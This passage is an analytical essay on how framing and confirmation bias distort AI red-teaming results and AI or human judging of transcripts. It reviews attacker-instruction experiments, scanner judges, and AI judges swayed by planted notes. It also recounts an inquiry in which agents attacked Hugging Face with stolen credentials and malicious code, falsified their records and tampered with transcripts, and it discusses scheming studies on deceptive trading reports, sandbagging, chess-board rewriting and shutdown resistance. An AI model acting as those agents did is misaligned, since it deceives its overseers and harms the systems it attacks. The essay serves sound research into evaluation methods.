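The researchers ran into this problem when they repeated the experiment with a more capable proprietary model, which they do not name, as the attacker. In their main analysis, which allows for templates differing for unknown reasons, the evidence that examples had an effect was borderline (p-values of 0.083 and 0.035 on two tests, where 0.05 is the usual threshold), and definitions missed the threshold on both tests (0.182 and 0.135). Both effects became highly significant when the researchers removed that allowance, which they did because it overlaps with the two properties, neither of which varies within a template. Their explanation is fair, but the same overlap means the data can't show whether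 the examples or some other feature of the templates made the difference.

They also used the proprietary model as a target. Specificity, examples and definitions all had detectable effects on it, though two of the three only just passed the threshold for significance. Length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no detectable effect (p = 0.328). The experiment is good evidence that instructions can change an automated attacker's success rate, but weaker evidence for any particular advice on how to write them.

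### Does the choice of risk matter as much as the choice of model?

Feffer and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how the four properties of the instructions change an attack's odds of success. The model also lets the baseline odds vary by target, type of harm and template, and estimates how much they vary. Attacks on a target that is one standard deviation easier than average have 1.31 times the odds of success. For a type of harm that is one standard deviation easier than average, the factor is 1.24. These factors would raise a success rate of 17%, roughly the overall rate, to about 21% and 20% respectively.

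The researchers conclude that the choice of risk matters nearly as much as the choice of model. The two factors support this, but the comparison depends heavily on which models they chose, and these five come from only two families. When they added the proprietary model as a sixth target, the standard deviation between targets rose from 0.273 to 1.742 in log-odds, raising the factor from 1.31 to about 5.7. With that spread, a target one standard deviation safer than average would give way between 3 and 4 times in 100 instead of 17. Unless the factor for the type of harm grew similarly, the choice of model matters much more than the choice of risk once the models differ as widely as those on the market. The effects of the instructions remained detectable with all six targets, so the main finding still holds.

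The choice of risk can change a red team's results for reasons other than framing. A model may be better protected against requests for poison than against requests for insults, in which case two exercises that each test one of these risks will get different rates, and both rates may be accurate.

The statistical model also leaves most of the variation between attempts unexplained. The four properties of the instructions account for about 6% of it (an R-squared of 0.062), and adding the starting levels for target, harm and template brings this to about 10% (0.101). These low figures rule out the idea that instructions more or less determine what a red team finds. But R-squared is often low when an outcome is either success or failure, because knowing that 22% of attempts succeed does little to predict which ones will. An organiser who publishes a success rate should still care whether it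 is 22% or 14%.

### Why finding few harms does not show that few exist

How much a clean report should reassure readers depends on the testers' chance of finding a problem that exists, which the previous section called d. In a red-team exercise, d depends partly on the instructions the testers receive.

How much a report of 100 attempts and no successes should lower a reader's estimate that a weakness exists depends on the testers' instructions. Suppose a model has a weakness, and each attempt has a 2% chance of finding it under one set of instructions and a 0.5% chance under another. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.98^100, or about 13%, under the better instructions and 0.995^100, or about 61%, under the worse ones. A reader who began with even odds that the weakness existed should lower its probability to about 12% after a clean result from the better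 instructions, but only to about 38% after one from the worse instructions. If the instructions gave the testers no chance of finding the weakness, the probability should stay at 50%.

A success rate also doesn't measure the quality of the attempts. Feffer and colleagues reproduce one attack prompt, from instructions to look for copyright violations, that asked for an original game design with the atmosphere of *Cyberpunk 2077* "without being a direct copy". A model could answer this without doing anything obviously wrong, so a refusal would not show that it protects copyright. Another prompt, from instructions to obtain a passage of *Snow Crash*, asked for a short poem about a hacker who steals source code. An exercise full of such prompts could produce a reassuring success rate without testing the weakness it was meant to test.

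The success rate also doesn't measure variety. Instructions that lead to 20 successes with the same trick score higher than instructions that lead to 10 successes with 10 different tricks, though a developer who wants to fix the model would probably learn more from the 10. The finding that definitions lower the success rate is therefore no reason to drop them, since they might still help testers cover more kinds of harm, which the experiment did not measure.

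### From framing to confirmation bias

These results are about framing, not confirmation bias. The attacker received different text and produced different attacks, but nothing in the experiment shows that it already held a belief about its targets. Feffer and colleagues describe the result as analogous to the framing effect that psychologists have found in people.

No human testers took part. People might respond to the same instructions more strongly than GLM-4.7-Flash did, or ignore the parts they thought foolish. The researchers cite earlier work in which people's expertise affected how they interpreted and questioned the framing of a problem.

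Framing can lead to confirmation bias when a company uses the results to justify the same framing again. For example, a company might believe that the main danger of its model is help with weapons. Its staff write instructions that name weapons, and the testers find very little, partly because the model refuses any request that explicitly mentions them. The instructions give the testers no reason to look for other harms, so they report none. The company then publishes the result as evidence that the model is safe, and uses the same instructions next year because they match what it thinks it knows about the model.

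The error is to conclude that the model is safe because the red team did not find what it was told to look for, when the exercise had little chance of finding anything that would have contradicted the company. Nobody lied or misread a transcript. Wason's students made much the same mistake. Someone convinced that a model is dangerous can make it too, by filling the instructions with worked examples of attacks and taking the higher success rate as proof of what they already thought.

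This explanation is plausible, but Feffer and colleagues did not test it, because they never varied what the writer of the instructions believed. A researcher could test it by telling some organisers that a model is safe and others that it is dangerous, then comparing the instructions they write. The researcher could also show both groups identical results and ask what they conclude.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that set out to study confirmation bias in human red-teamers, though they were attacking a computer network and not an AI model. The project ran three experiments between July 2024 and March 2025. In each, 19 or 20 skilled attackers spent two eight-hour days trying to break into a simulated company network of about 40 machines, while the researchers recorded their keystrokes and notes. In the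 first experiment, the researchers planted misleading files, account names and commands designed to provoke five biases, including confirmation bias. They removed these triggers for the second experiment and put improved ones into the third.

Beltz and colleagues present the experiments as data sets for other researchers to analyse. These researchers can use the design to measure confirmation bias in red-teamers, but the design alone does not show how common or strong the bias is. They will also have to separate confirmation bias from the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already spent on it. The paper groups the two together and gives one kind of trigger for both: false leads that encourage an attacker to persist down a dead end. An attacker who persists may be reading every new clue as support for the chosen path, or may be unwilling to waste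 three hours of work. In the second experiment, Beltz and colleagues added hourly questions about the attackers' reasoning, which may help to distinguish the two causes.

### Assumptions in the team, the threat model and the prompts

An organiser's assumptions can influence a red team through the choice of testers as well as through instructions, as a study from KAIST shows. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are widely stereotyped as less able than their peers from prestigious universities in the capital. The participants tried to make language models express this stereotype, using strategies based on their own experiences of discrimination.

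There is a good case for choosing such a team. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had missed. They also cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, and they take the difference as evidence of the members' expertise. They may well be right, since people notice insults aimed at them that others overlook, but the difference doesn't by itself show which group is more accurate.

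The team also had reasons to expect prejudice. To find people with relevant experience, the researchers had asked applicants to describe bad experiences with the stereotype. The instructions, which Feffer and colleagues reprint as their KAIST template, told participants to think about how an AI might respond with prejudice, make it say something harmful, and then judge how harmful the response was. This is a sensible way to discover whether a model can express the stereotype, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users encounter it. A team of outsiders, however, might read a prejudiced answer and see nothing wrong.

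The threat model also contains assumptions. In the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, threat models ranged from specific national security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general. Organisers often prefer a broad threat model because they hope testers will try many different things, but rushed testers may all settle on whatever is easiest. A narrow threat model avoids this but requires organisers to decide in advance where the danger lies.

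Some critics think AI red teams rarely question that decision. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, point out that militaries developed red-teaming partly to challenge their own assumptions. Israel set up a unit to argue against prevailing views after the Yom Kippur War of 1973 surprised its intelligence services. The United States adopted formal red teams after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for similar reasons. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have mostly dropped this purpose. Their testers look for flaws in a finished model, but they could also ask at the outset whether the problem needs AI at all, or what the developers have assumed about users.

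This argument rests on history and experience, without an experiment to show that broader red-teaming finds more. If it is right, though, AI companies have made a practice meant to counter confirmation bias vulnerable to it, because a team that attacks only the risks on its list will never discover that the list is wrong.

Prompt datasets, collections of ready-made attacks, can pass one group's assumptions to many later exercises. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse these datasets. Ten reused existing datasets in their research and usually adopted their definitions of harm along with the prompts. They did so because reuse takes fewer resources and lets researchers compare their results with earlier work.

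The interviews also show that the original choices can be personal. One participant used mostly prompts about illegal activity because he thought fake news about celebrities mattered less. Another, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Each decision is defensible, but someone who later downloads the data sees only the prompts that were selected.

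Filtering can limit a dataset to harms that automated tools already detect. One participant used a moderation tool to find adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose responses a second tool classified as harmful. If a developer tests a model on such a dataset and finds few problems, the result provides very little evidence about harms the tools miss.

Researchers can also derive the categories from the data. One participant in the interviews fixed 22 categories of risk before testing began, while another read real conversations and then sorted them into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that fixed categories can miss unexpected harms, whereas categories drawn from the data depend more on the judgement of the person sorting. This reliance on judgement leaves more room for bias when the evidence is classified.

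All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields. Only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence of academic practice than of practice at AI companies.

### The case for publishing the instructions

Feffer and colleagues argue that organisers should disclose their instructions because these are part of the method. They call an attack success rate "uninterpretable" without them, which is too strong. A reader can still distinguish a model against which 60 of 100 attacks succeed from one against which only two do, because no property of the instructions in the experiment changed the average by nearly that much.

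Their argument is much more persuasive for small differences, which are often the ones that companies report. Suppose a company tests a model using instructions with examples, changes its safety training, and tests again using instructions without them. If the difference in the experiment carried over, the success rate would fall from 22 to 14 in 100 even if the new training had no effect. The company might sincerely report that it had cut successful attacks by a third. Only someone who could compare the two sets of instructions would spot the mistake.

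In the 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour from three of the six exercises, and the full set of 38,961 attacks from only one. Their questions for organisers include why one vulnerability took priority over others and what blind spots the team might have. The answers would reveal assumptions that the instructions alone may not.

The main objection to full disclosure is that detailed instructions can help real attackers. For such cases, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the instructions along their thirteen dimensions instead of printing them. This would be clearly better than disclosing nothing, but two sets of instructions can have similar descriptions and still perform differently. With the more capable attacker, a template one standard deviation better than average had about 1.6 times the odds of success, even after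 the analysis allowed for length, specificity, examples and definitions. Anyone checking a surprising result will therefore want the full text, which an organiser could provide in confidence. The researchers keep their own most sensitive material, the collection of attacks and responses, off the public record and offer it on request to other researchers and to safety teams at the developers concerned.

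## How human and AI judges read the evidence

The judge of an output or transcript may be a person, an AI model or a list of keywords, and all three make mistakes. If the mistakes tend to match what people expected, the report will seem to confirm their expectations.

### People checking an AI's answers

In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people checking answers from a model that often knew more than they did. Scalable oversight is the search for ways a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system. A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had encouraged researchers in the field because people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone.

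Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 conversations. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who reached the wrong one (5.6), and people who sent none did best. This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting whatever the model says. With this strategy, a person and a model together can be more accurate than either alone, even if the person never catches the model in a mistake. But it is no use as oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything.

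Harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. But it makes the 2022 result much weaker evidence that ordinary people can find a capable model's errors by questioning it.

In the researchers' own main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer, revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools, and gave a final probability. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was correct most of the time but not always, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions. For one group, GPT-4 also wrote six questions about each of its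 answers to guide their checking.

The guidance didn't help. Participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would have scored 75% by skipping the research and accepting every answer from GPT-4. The guidance may have been poor, because experts who looked at the twelve wrong answers thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

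The evidence of confirmation bias is that participants were, on average, more confident in those twelve wrong answers after the research than before it. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

A careful person can also become more confident in a wrong answer, because finding no contradiction is weak evidence that the answer is right. But average confidence in wrong answers should fall. Suppose a participant starts 75% confident in an answer, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction 30% of the time if the answer is wrong and 10% of the time if it is right. Finding no contradiction should raise the participant's confidence to 79%, and finding one should lower it to 50%. Over many wrong answers, confidence should average about 71%.

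The participants' confidence rose instead. They must have given too much weight to supporting information, or too little to the chance that their search had missed something. But there were only twelve questions, so a few misleading web pages could account for part of the rise.

The experiment also can't show how much GPT-4's answer changed what people looked for, because both groups saw the answer before they did their research and no group researched the same questions without it. It does show that people failed to correct a mistaken starting belief.

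Unlike these freelancers, investigators reading incident records usually know the field, can argue with colleagues, and may distrust the model from the start. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker in expert judges. The closest match to the freelancers is an investigator checking an AI-written summary, who also reads the conclusion first, has little time, and searches material that is hard to interpret. The study is a good reason to worry about that situation, but it is weak evidence about how experts read raw transcripts.

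### The same outputs with a different judge

People never read most red-team outputs because there are too many. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source program that sends ready-made attacks to a model and counts the successes. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models in 25 categories of attack and scored each response twice, once with Garak's own judges, which are mostly rules that match keywords or patterns, and once with the language model Grok-4.1.

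The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the Misleading category, they differed on 97%. The attacks and outputs were identical, so the attack success rate in these categories depends mostly on who does the judging.

Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference to test which judge was better. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of responses, while Grok agreed with it on 89%. The keyword rules did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing all of them with a language model would have made some results worse.

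These figures are rates of agreement between AI models. To check the reference labels, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In ten of the fourteen disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a success where the author saw a failure. One person's labels are a weak check on the accuracy figures, but the disagreement between Garak's judges and Grok doesn't depend on the reference.

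Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They based this margin of error on the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The success rate would move that far only if every disagreement pushed it in the same direction, and in practice some would cancel out.

All of this can lead to confirmation bias, though it isn't confirmation bias itself, because a keyword rule has no expectations. A team that tries several judges and reports the one whose rate looks "about right" has chosen the result to fit what it expected.

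According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues find mismatched comparisons in red-teaming, similar to comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, which medical researchers would not do. For example, one team may count an attack as successful if a single attempt works, while another counts it if any of several attempts works. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will succeed against the same model.

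The judge matters for the second condition. A red team wants to know which outputs a careful expert would say meet its definition of harm, and the judge stands in for that expert. Even a judge that matched the expert perfectly couldn't correct a bad definition, such as Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a rule that treats any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable.

### How a judge's errors change the reported rate

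Two numbers describe how often a judge is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge counts as harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the judge counts as harmless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula that relates them to the rate a report will show:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

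Suppose 5% of attacks actually succeed and the judge has a sensitivity of 90%. If its specificity is also 90%, the reported success rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%. The first product is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the false alarms. If its specificity is 98%, the reported rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%.

If 5% of attacks succeed and a judge classifies both successful and failed attacks correctly 90% of the time, it will report a success rate of 14%, nearly triple the true rate. About two-thirds of the successes it reports will be false alarms, because there are 19 failed attacks for every successful one, and so many more chances to mistake a failure for a success.

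False alarms can also hide an improvement. If the developer fixes the model so that only 1% of attacks succeed, the judge with 90% specificity will report a success rate of 10.8%. The reported rate will have fallen by less than a quarter, even though the true rate fell by 80%.

Confirmation bias can change both of these numbers. A judge who is convinced that a model is dangerous will probably count more borderline outputs as harmful, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. If this lowered the judge's specificity from 98% to 90%, the reported rate would more than double with no change in the model. A judge convinced that the model is safe would tend to miss real successes. Collecting more outputs doesn't solve either problem, because each judge's errors are in the same direction.

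### AI judges that have been told what to expect

Several recent experiments tested whether an expectation in the prompt changes an AI judge's verdicts. The most detailed, *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), used judges that could check the facts for themselves by running code, querying databases and inspecting the files an agent had left behind.

Each judge decided three times whether an agent had completed its task, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still failed the run.

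Brown and colleagues tested four judges from three model families on five sets of tasks. The false note led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts on every set, up to 40% in the worst case. A much weaker note, whose supposed writer admitted to only skimming the run, still led judges to reverse about one in ten.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, a note stating that the agent had made a certain kind of error had far more effect than one asking the judge to check for that error. The effect was larger when the note came from an expert than from an earlier AI judge, and larger when it used the word "definitely" than "might". A note that named a reviewer but gave no opinion had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Investigators who use AI judges should therefore ask "did the agent deceive its user?" and leave out what they or anyone else already thinks.

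Much of what Brown and colleagues call confirmation bias looks more like deference. They had another AI model compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. In 67–75% of the cases involving the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words, and then gave the verdict in the note. Confirmation bias better describes the cases in which a judge stopped at the first sign that supported the note, or made up support for it. The two smaller judges made these errors more often.

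Giving a judge more evidence should help if the judge stops looking too early, but probably not if it already has the right answer and then abandons it. The Claude judges' verdicts were slightly more likely to change in runs where they had investigated more. But the correlations are only about 0.2, and difficult tasks could cause both the extra work and the changed verdicts.

An expert's confident opinion is usually worth something, so judges have some reason to give it weight. Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes but also discarded helpful corrections.

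Example verdicts can also create an expectation, even when nobody states an opinion. People often include a few in an AI judge's prompt to show what they want. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when most of the examples were acceptances, a judge accepted 86% of answers on one data set and 83% on another. These rates were 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points above the human consensus. Examples that were mostly rejections had almost no effect.

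Brown and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. On four of their five sets of tasks, false notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes claiming success. The two studies used very different tasks and prompts, so both results can be right. A team therefore can't correct for this bias by assuming that AI judges are generally too lenient or too harsh, and has to test its own judge with its own prompt.

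Newer AI judges still seem to be biased. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o's verdicts shifted when researchers changed only the labels on two texts, such as "new" and "old" or "expert" and "human". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests covering several kinds of bias. The median language-model judge from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

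### GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face relied on AI readers for nearly all of its analysis. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, puts the total length of the transcripts at roughly 10,000 novels, far more than three people could read in six days.

The investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the model for free, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits. OpenAI also let them use a version without the usual filters for hacking content, which had interfered with the work at first. The arrangement was practical, but it was awkward because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model.

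Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that the analysis agents made twelve sweeps through the final set of transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or attacking Hugging Face. In each stretch of text, Sol listed the most relevant passages and rated them from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, then wrote reports. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output of some sweeps, including one on how agents organised themselves into teams.

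The investigators caught several errors. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep that finally detected agents falsifying their own records found 96 clear cases, but it missed the agent that had started the message board, even though that agent had also falsified its records.

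Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the case never made clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

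Wijk told The New York Times, in the article republished by The Indian Express, that the dominant problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous", and that the agents' private vocabulary often confused it. In the same article, Greenblatt said that no single AI system could read all the data, so each one might form a wrong impression from its part and pass that on to the investigators.

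Sol's credulity isn't necessarily confirmation bias. Nobody has shown that it expected the agents to be innocent, and a one-sided account can mislead a reader who has no expectations. The investigators were at greater risk of confirmation bias, because Sol chose many of the anecdotes they read and wrote the summaries, and they often couldn't read enough of the transcript to verify what had happened. Recchia's participants were in a similar situation.

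Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt acknowledge that their analysis agents' biases probably "colored" their impressions. They worry that Sol made the attackers' reasoning and deception look too innocent and their coordination too impressive. A sceptical reader therefore can't correct for these biases by assuming that everything was a little worse than described, or that everything was a little less dramatic.

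They also couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have detected one. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that future investigators may have one.

These problems affect some findings much more than others. The analysis agents helped build a method for estimating when each action took place, and the investigators could test it against about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, although estimates near the beginning or end of a transcript could be hours off. Tasks with known answers are good to delegate because the investigators can check how well the agent did.

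The figure of 700 attackers came from one of Sol's sweeps and is also fairly robust. If Sol counted 700 attackers among 1,200 agents on the board, but misclassified 5% of the attackers and 5% of the other agents, the true number would be about 711. The error is small because false alarms and misses nearly cancel out when a behaviour is this common.

The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts is much less certain. One sweep put it at 20% or more. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. The investigators give the lower figure in the main text and explain the higher one in a footnote, and they expect the lower one to be an underestimate. A more accurate judge wouldn't settle the matter, because the two figures are based on different criteria.

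The investigators think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but that a similar inquiry without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They are probably right, given the amount of text. The realistic alternative was a much smaller investigation in which three people read a few dozen transcripts, which would have had its own selection problems.

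### Spot checks

The most obvious safeguard is for a person to check some of the AI judge's work. This catches false alarms well, since the checker can read the passage and see that nothing harmful happened. The Hugging Face investigators still found the checking hard, because short passages made little sense without the surrounding pages.

Spot checks are much worse at catching what the judge missed. The checker has to read transcripts that the judge cleared, and most of those contain no harmful behaviour. If the judge missed harmful behaviour in 1% of the transcripts it cleared, a person who reads 50 of them at random has only about a 40% chance of finding even one of the misses. The investigators read some random pieces of transcripts, but an analysis agent had already picked out most of what they read by hand.

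A checker who knows the judge's verdict may also look for reasons to agree with it. Hiding the verdict until the checker has reached their own would help.

### Several judges

Another remedy is to accept the majority verdict of several AI judges. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found that all nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test.

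A standard formula converts the overlap into an effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

In this panel ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

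Choosing judges that are less alike may help less than expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In a study by Erez and colleagues, a majority vote of three language models agreed with the reference on 88.1% of responses, slightly less than the best of the three did alone (89.3%).

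A panel of AI judges is especially weak against an expectation stated in the prompt, because every judge normally gets the same prompt. The false note in Brown and colleagues' experiment affected judges from all three model families. If investigators tell ten different models that an expert has already found deception, and most of the ten find it too, their agreement is weak evidence that the deception is real.

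The panel is still useful when its members disagree. If they split on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, so reading those transcripts is a sensible use of people's limited time. People also need to read some of the transcripts on which all the judges agree, because those will include any errors that every judge shares.

### Samples labelled by people

A team can also measure its judge's errors and correct for them. People label a random sample of outputs, and the team compares their labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this, with a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in the estimates. The correction is the earlier formula solved for the true rate:

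true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 14% and sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the formula gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 5%, which is correct.

When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the judge's assumed specificity can cause a large relative error in the corrected rate. If the specificity were really 92%, the observed rate would be 12.1%. A team that still believed it was 90% would calculate a true rate of 2.6%, about half the right answer.

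An estimate from a small sample can easily be wrong by that much. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used 164 labelled pairs to calibrate an AI judge that then classified 65,704 pairs. The judge was right on 91 of the 94 negative labelled pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. With only three errors in the sample, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The researchers allowed for this in their confidence intervals, but they also had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

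That assumption is doubtful in red-teaming. In the Garak experiment, Grok matched the reference on every response in one of the unstable categories but on only 74% in another. Labels from one kind of attack may therefore be of little use for estimating the judge's errors on another.

The same difficulty arises when a company compares an old model with a new one. Suppose its staff label outputs from the old model only and use those labels to correct the judge's estimates of the harmful output rate for both. If the new model's harmful outputs are subtler, the judge will miss more of them, and the new model will look safer than it is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing a calibration this way can badly bias a comparison when the judge is weak. A weak judge makes the denominator of the correction formula small, which magnifies any error in the numerator.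 If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the denominator is 0.8 and the error grows by a factor of 1.25. If both are 60%, the denominator is 0.2 and the error grows by a factor of five.

The method also assumes that the people who label the sample are right. It measures how far the judge's labels differ from theirs, so if they all expect the model to be dangerous and therefore label borderline outputs as harmful, the correction will move the judge's results towards their expectation. A larger sample would make the corrected rate more precise but wouldn't reduce this bias.

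## Inferring motives, and testing rival explanations

Once investigators agree on what an AI system did, they usually want to know why. They have to infer the motive from the transcript.

One experiment reviewed by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, shows how hard this can be. Researchers told a model to manage a stock portfolio, put it under pressure with a supposed email from its manager, and gave it an insider tip. When it later had to report to the manager, the model sometimes reasoned that it "can't admit to acting on insider information" and wrote a misleading account. There are at least five possible explanations, and each suggests a different follow-up test:

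| Explanation | What it would mean here | A change that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | The model wanted to protect its profits or itself | Remove the pressure and see whether it still lies |
| Reward-seeking | Training had taught it to write whatever gets a good rating | Tell it that honest reports get the best rating |
| Confusion | It didn't realise that the trade was forbidden | Ask it whether the trade was allowed |
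| Role-play | It recognised a story about a crooked trader and played the part | Use a more ordinary setting |
| Faulty test | The scenario left it few other ways to do its job | Add an honest way to succeed |

The model's remark is strong evidence against confusion, but it hardly helps distinguish between the other four explanations. A model playing a crooked trader would write much the same thing as a model that really meant to deceive.

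### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine signs to make new meanings. But she may simply have been naming the water and then the bird.

The psychologist Herb Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would become an interpreter. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and the recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace asked whether the animals had merely learned that signing quickly and almost at random would bring the treat sooner.

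Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think research on AI scheming has made similar mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intend. The team first criticizes the field's use of anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

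Summerfield and colleagues also find weak controls. One study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, compared models told to give wrong answers with models told to give right ones. The difference shows that models follow instructions, which is much less alarming than models hiding their abilities on their own initiative. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included some unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the main finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

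Their third complaint is that researchers lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, so a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would call this an existential risk. But if the choice is between completing a task and allowing a shutdown, researchers take the same wavering as evidence that the model resists human control.

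Finally, they object to words that attribute human mental states to models. A model can play many roles, and playing one convincingly does not show that it has that character's motives, just as an actor who plays a gangster does not reveal a wish to rob anyone.

Summerfield and colleagues warn that confirmation bias may lead researchers who worry about AI to over-interpret signs of bad behaviour, and they say that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers. Their warning is a good reason to check the work carefully, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. The warning is also an inference about motive, and they did not measure how often worried researchers misread their evidence.

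### The replies, and what happened in 2026

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is catastrophic. They reply that without repeated trials nobody can tell a lasting tendency from an accident, just as one wrong call by a tennis player doesn't show whether the player cheats. This is right about tendencies, but a single well-documented case can still prove that a behavior is possible.

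Another objection is that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming because waiting could be disastrous. They answer that the importance of a conclusion shouldn't affect how we assess the evidence for it. For example, it is reasonable to evacuate a building over a 5% chance of fire without believing it is probably on fire.

They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI models are improving quickly and chimpanzees were not. Researchers may therefore sometimes have to publish before they have run every control.

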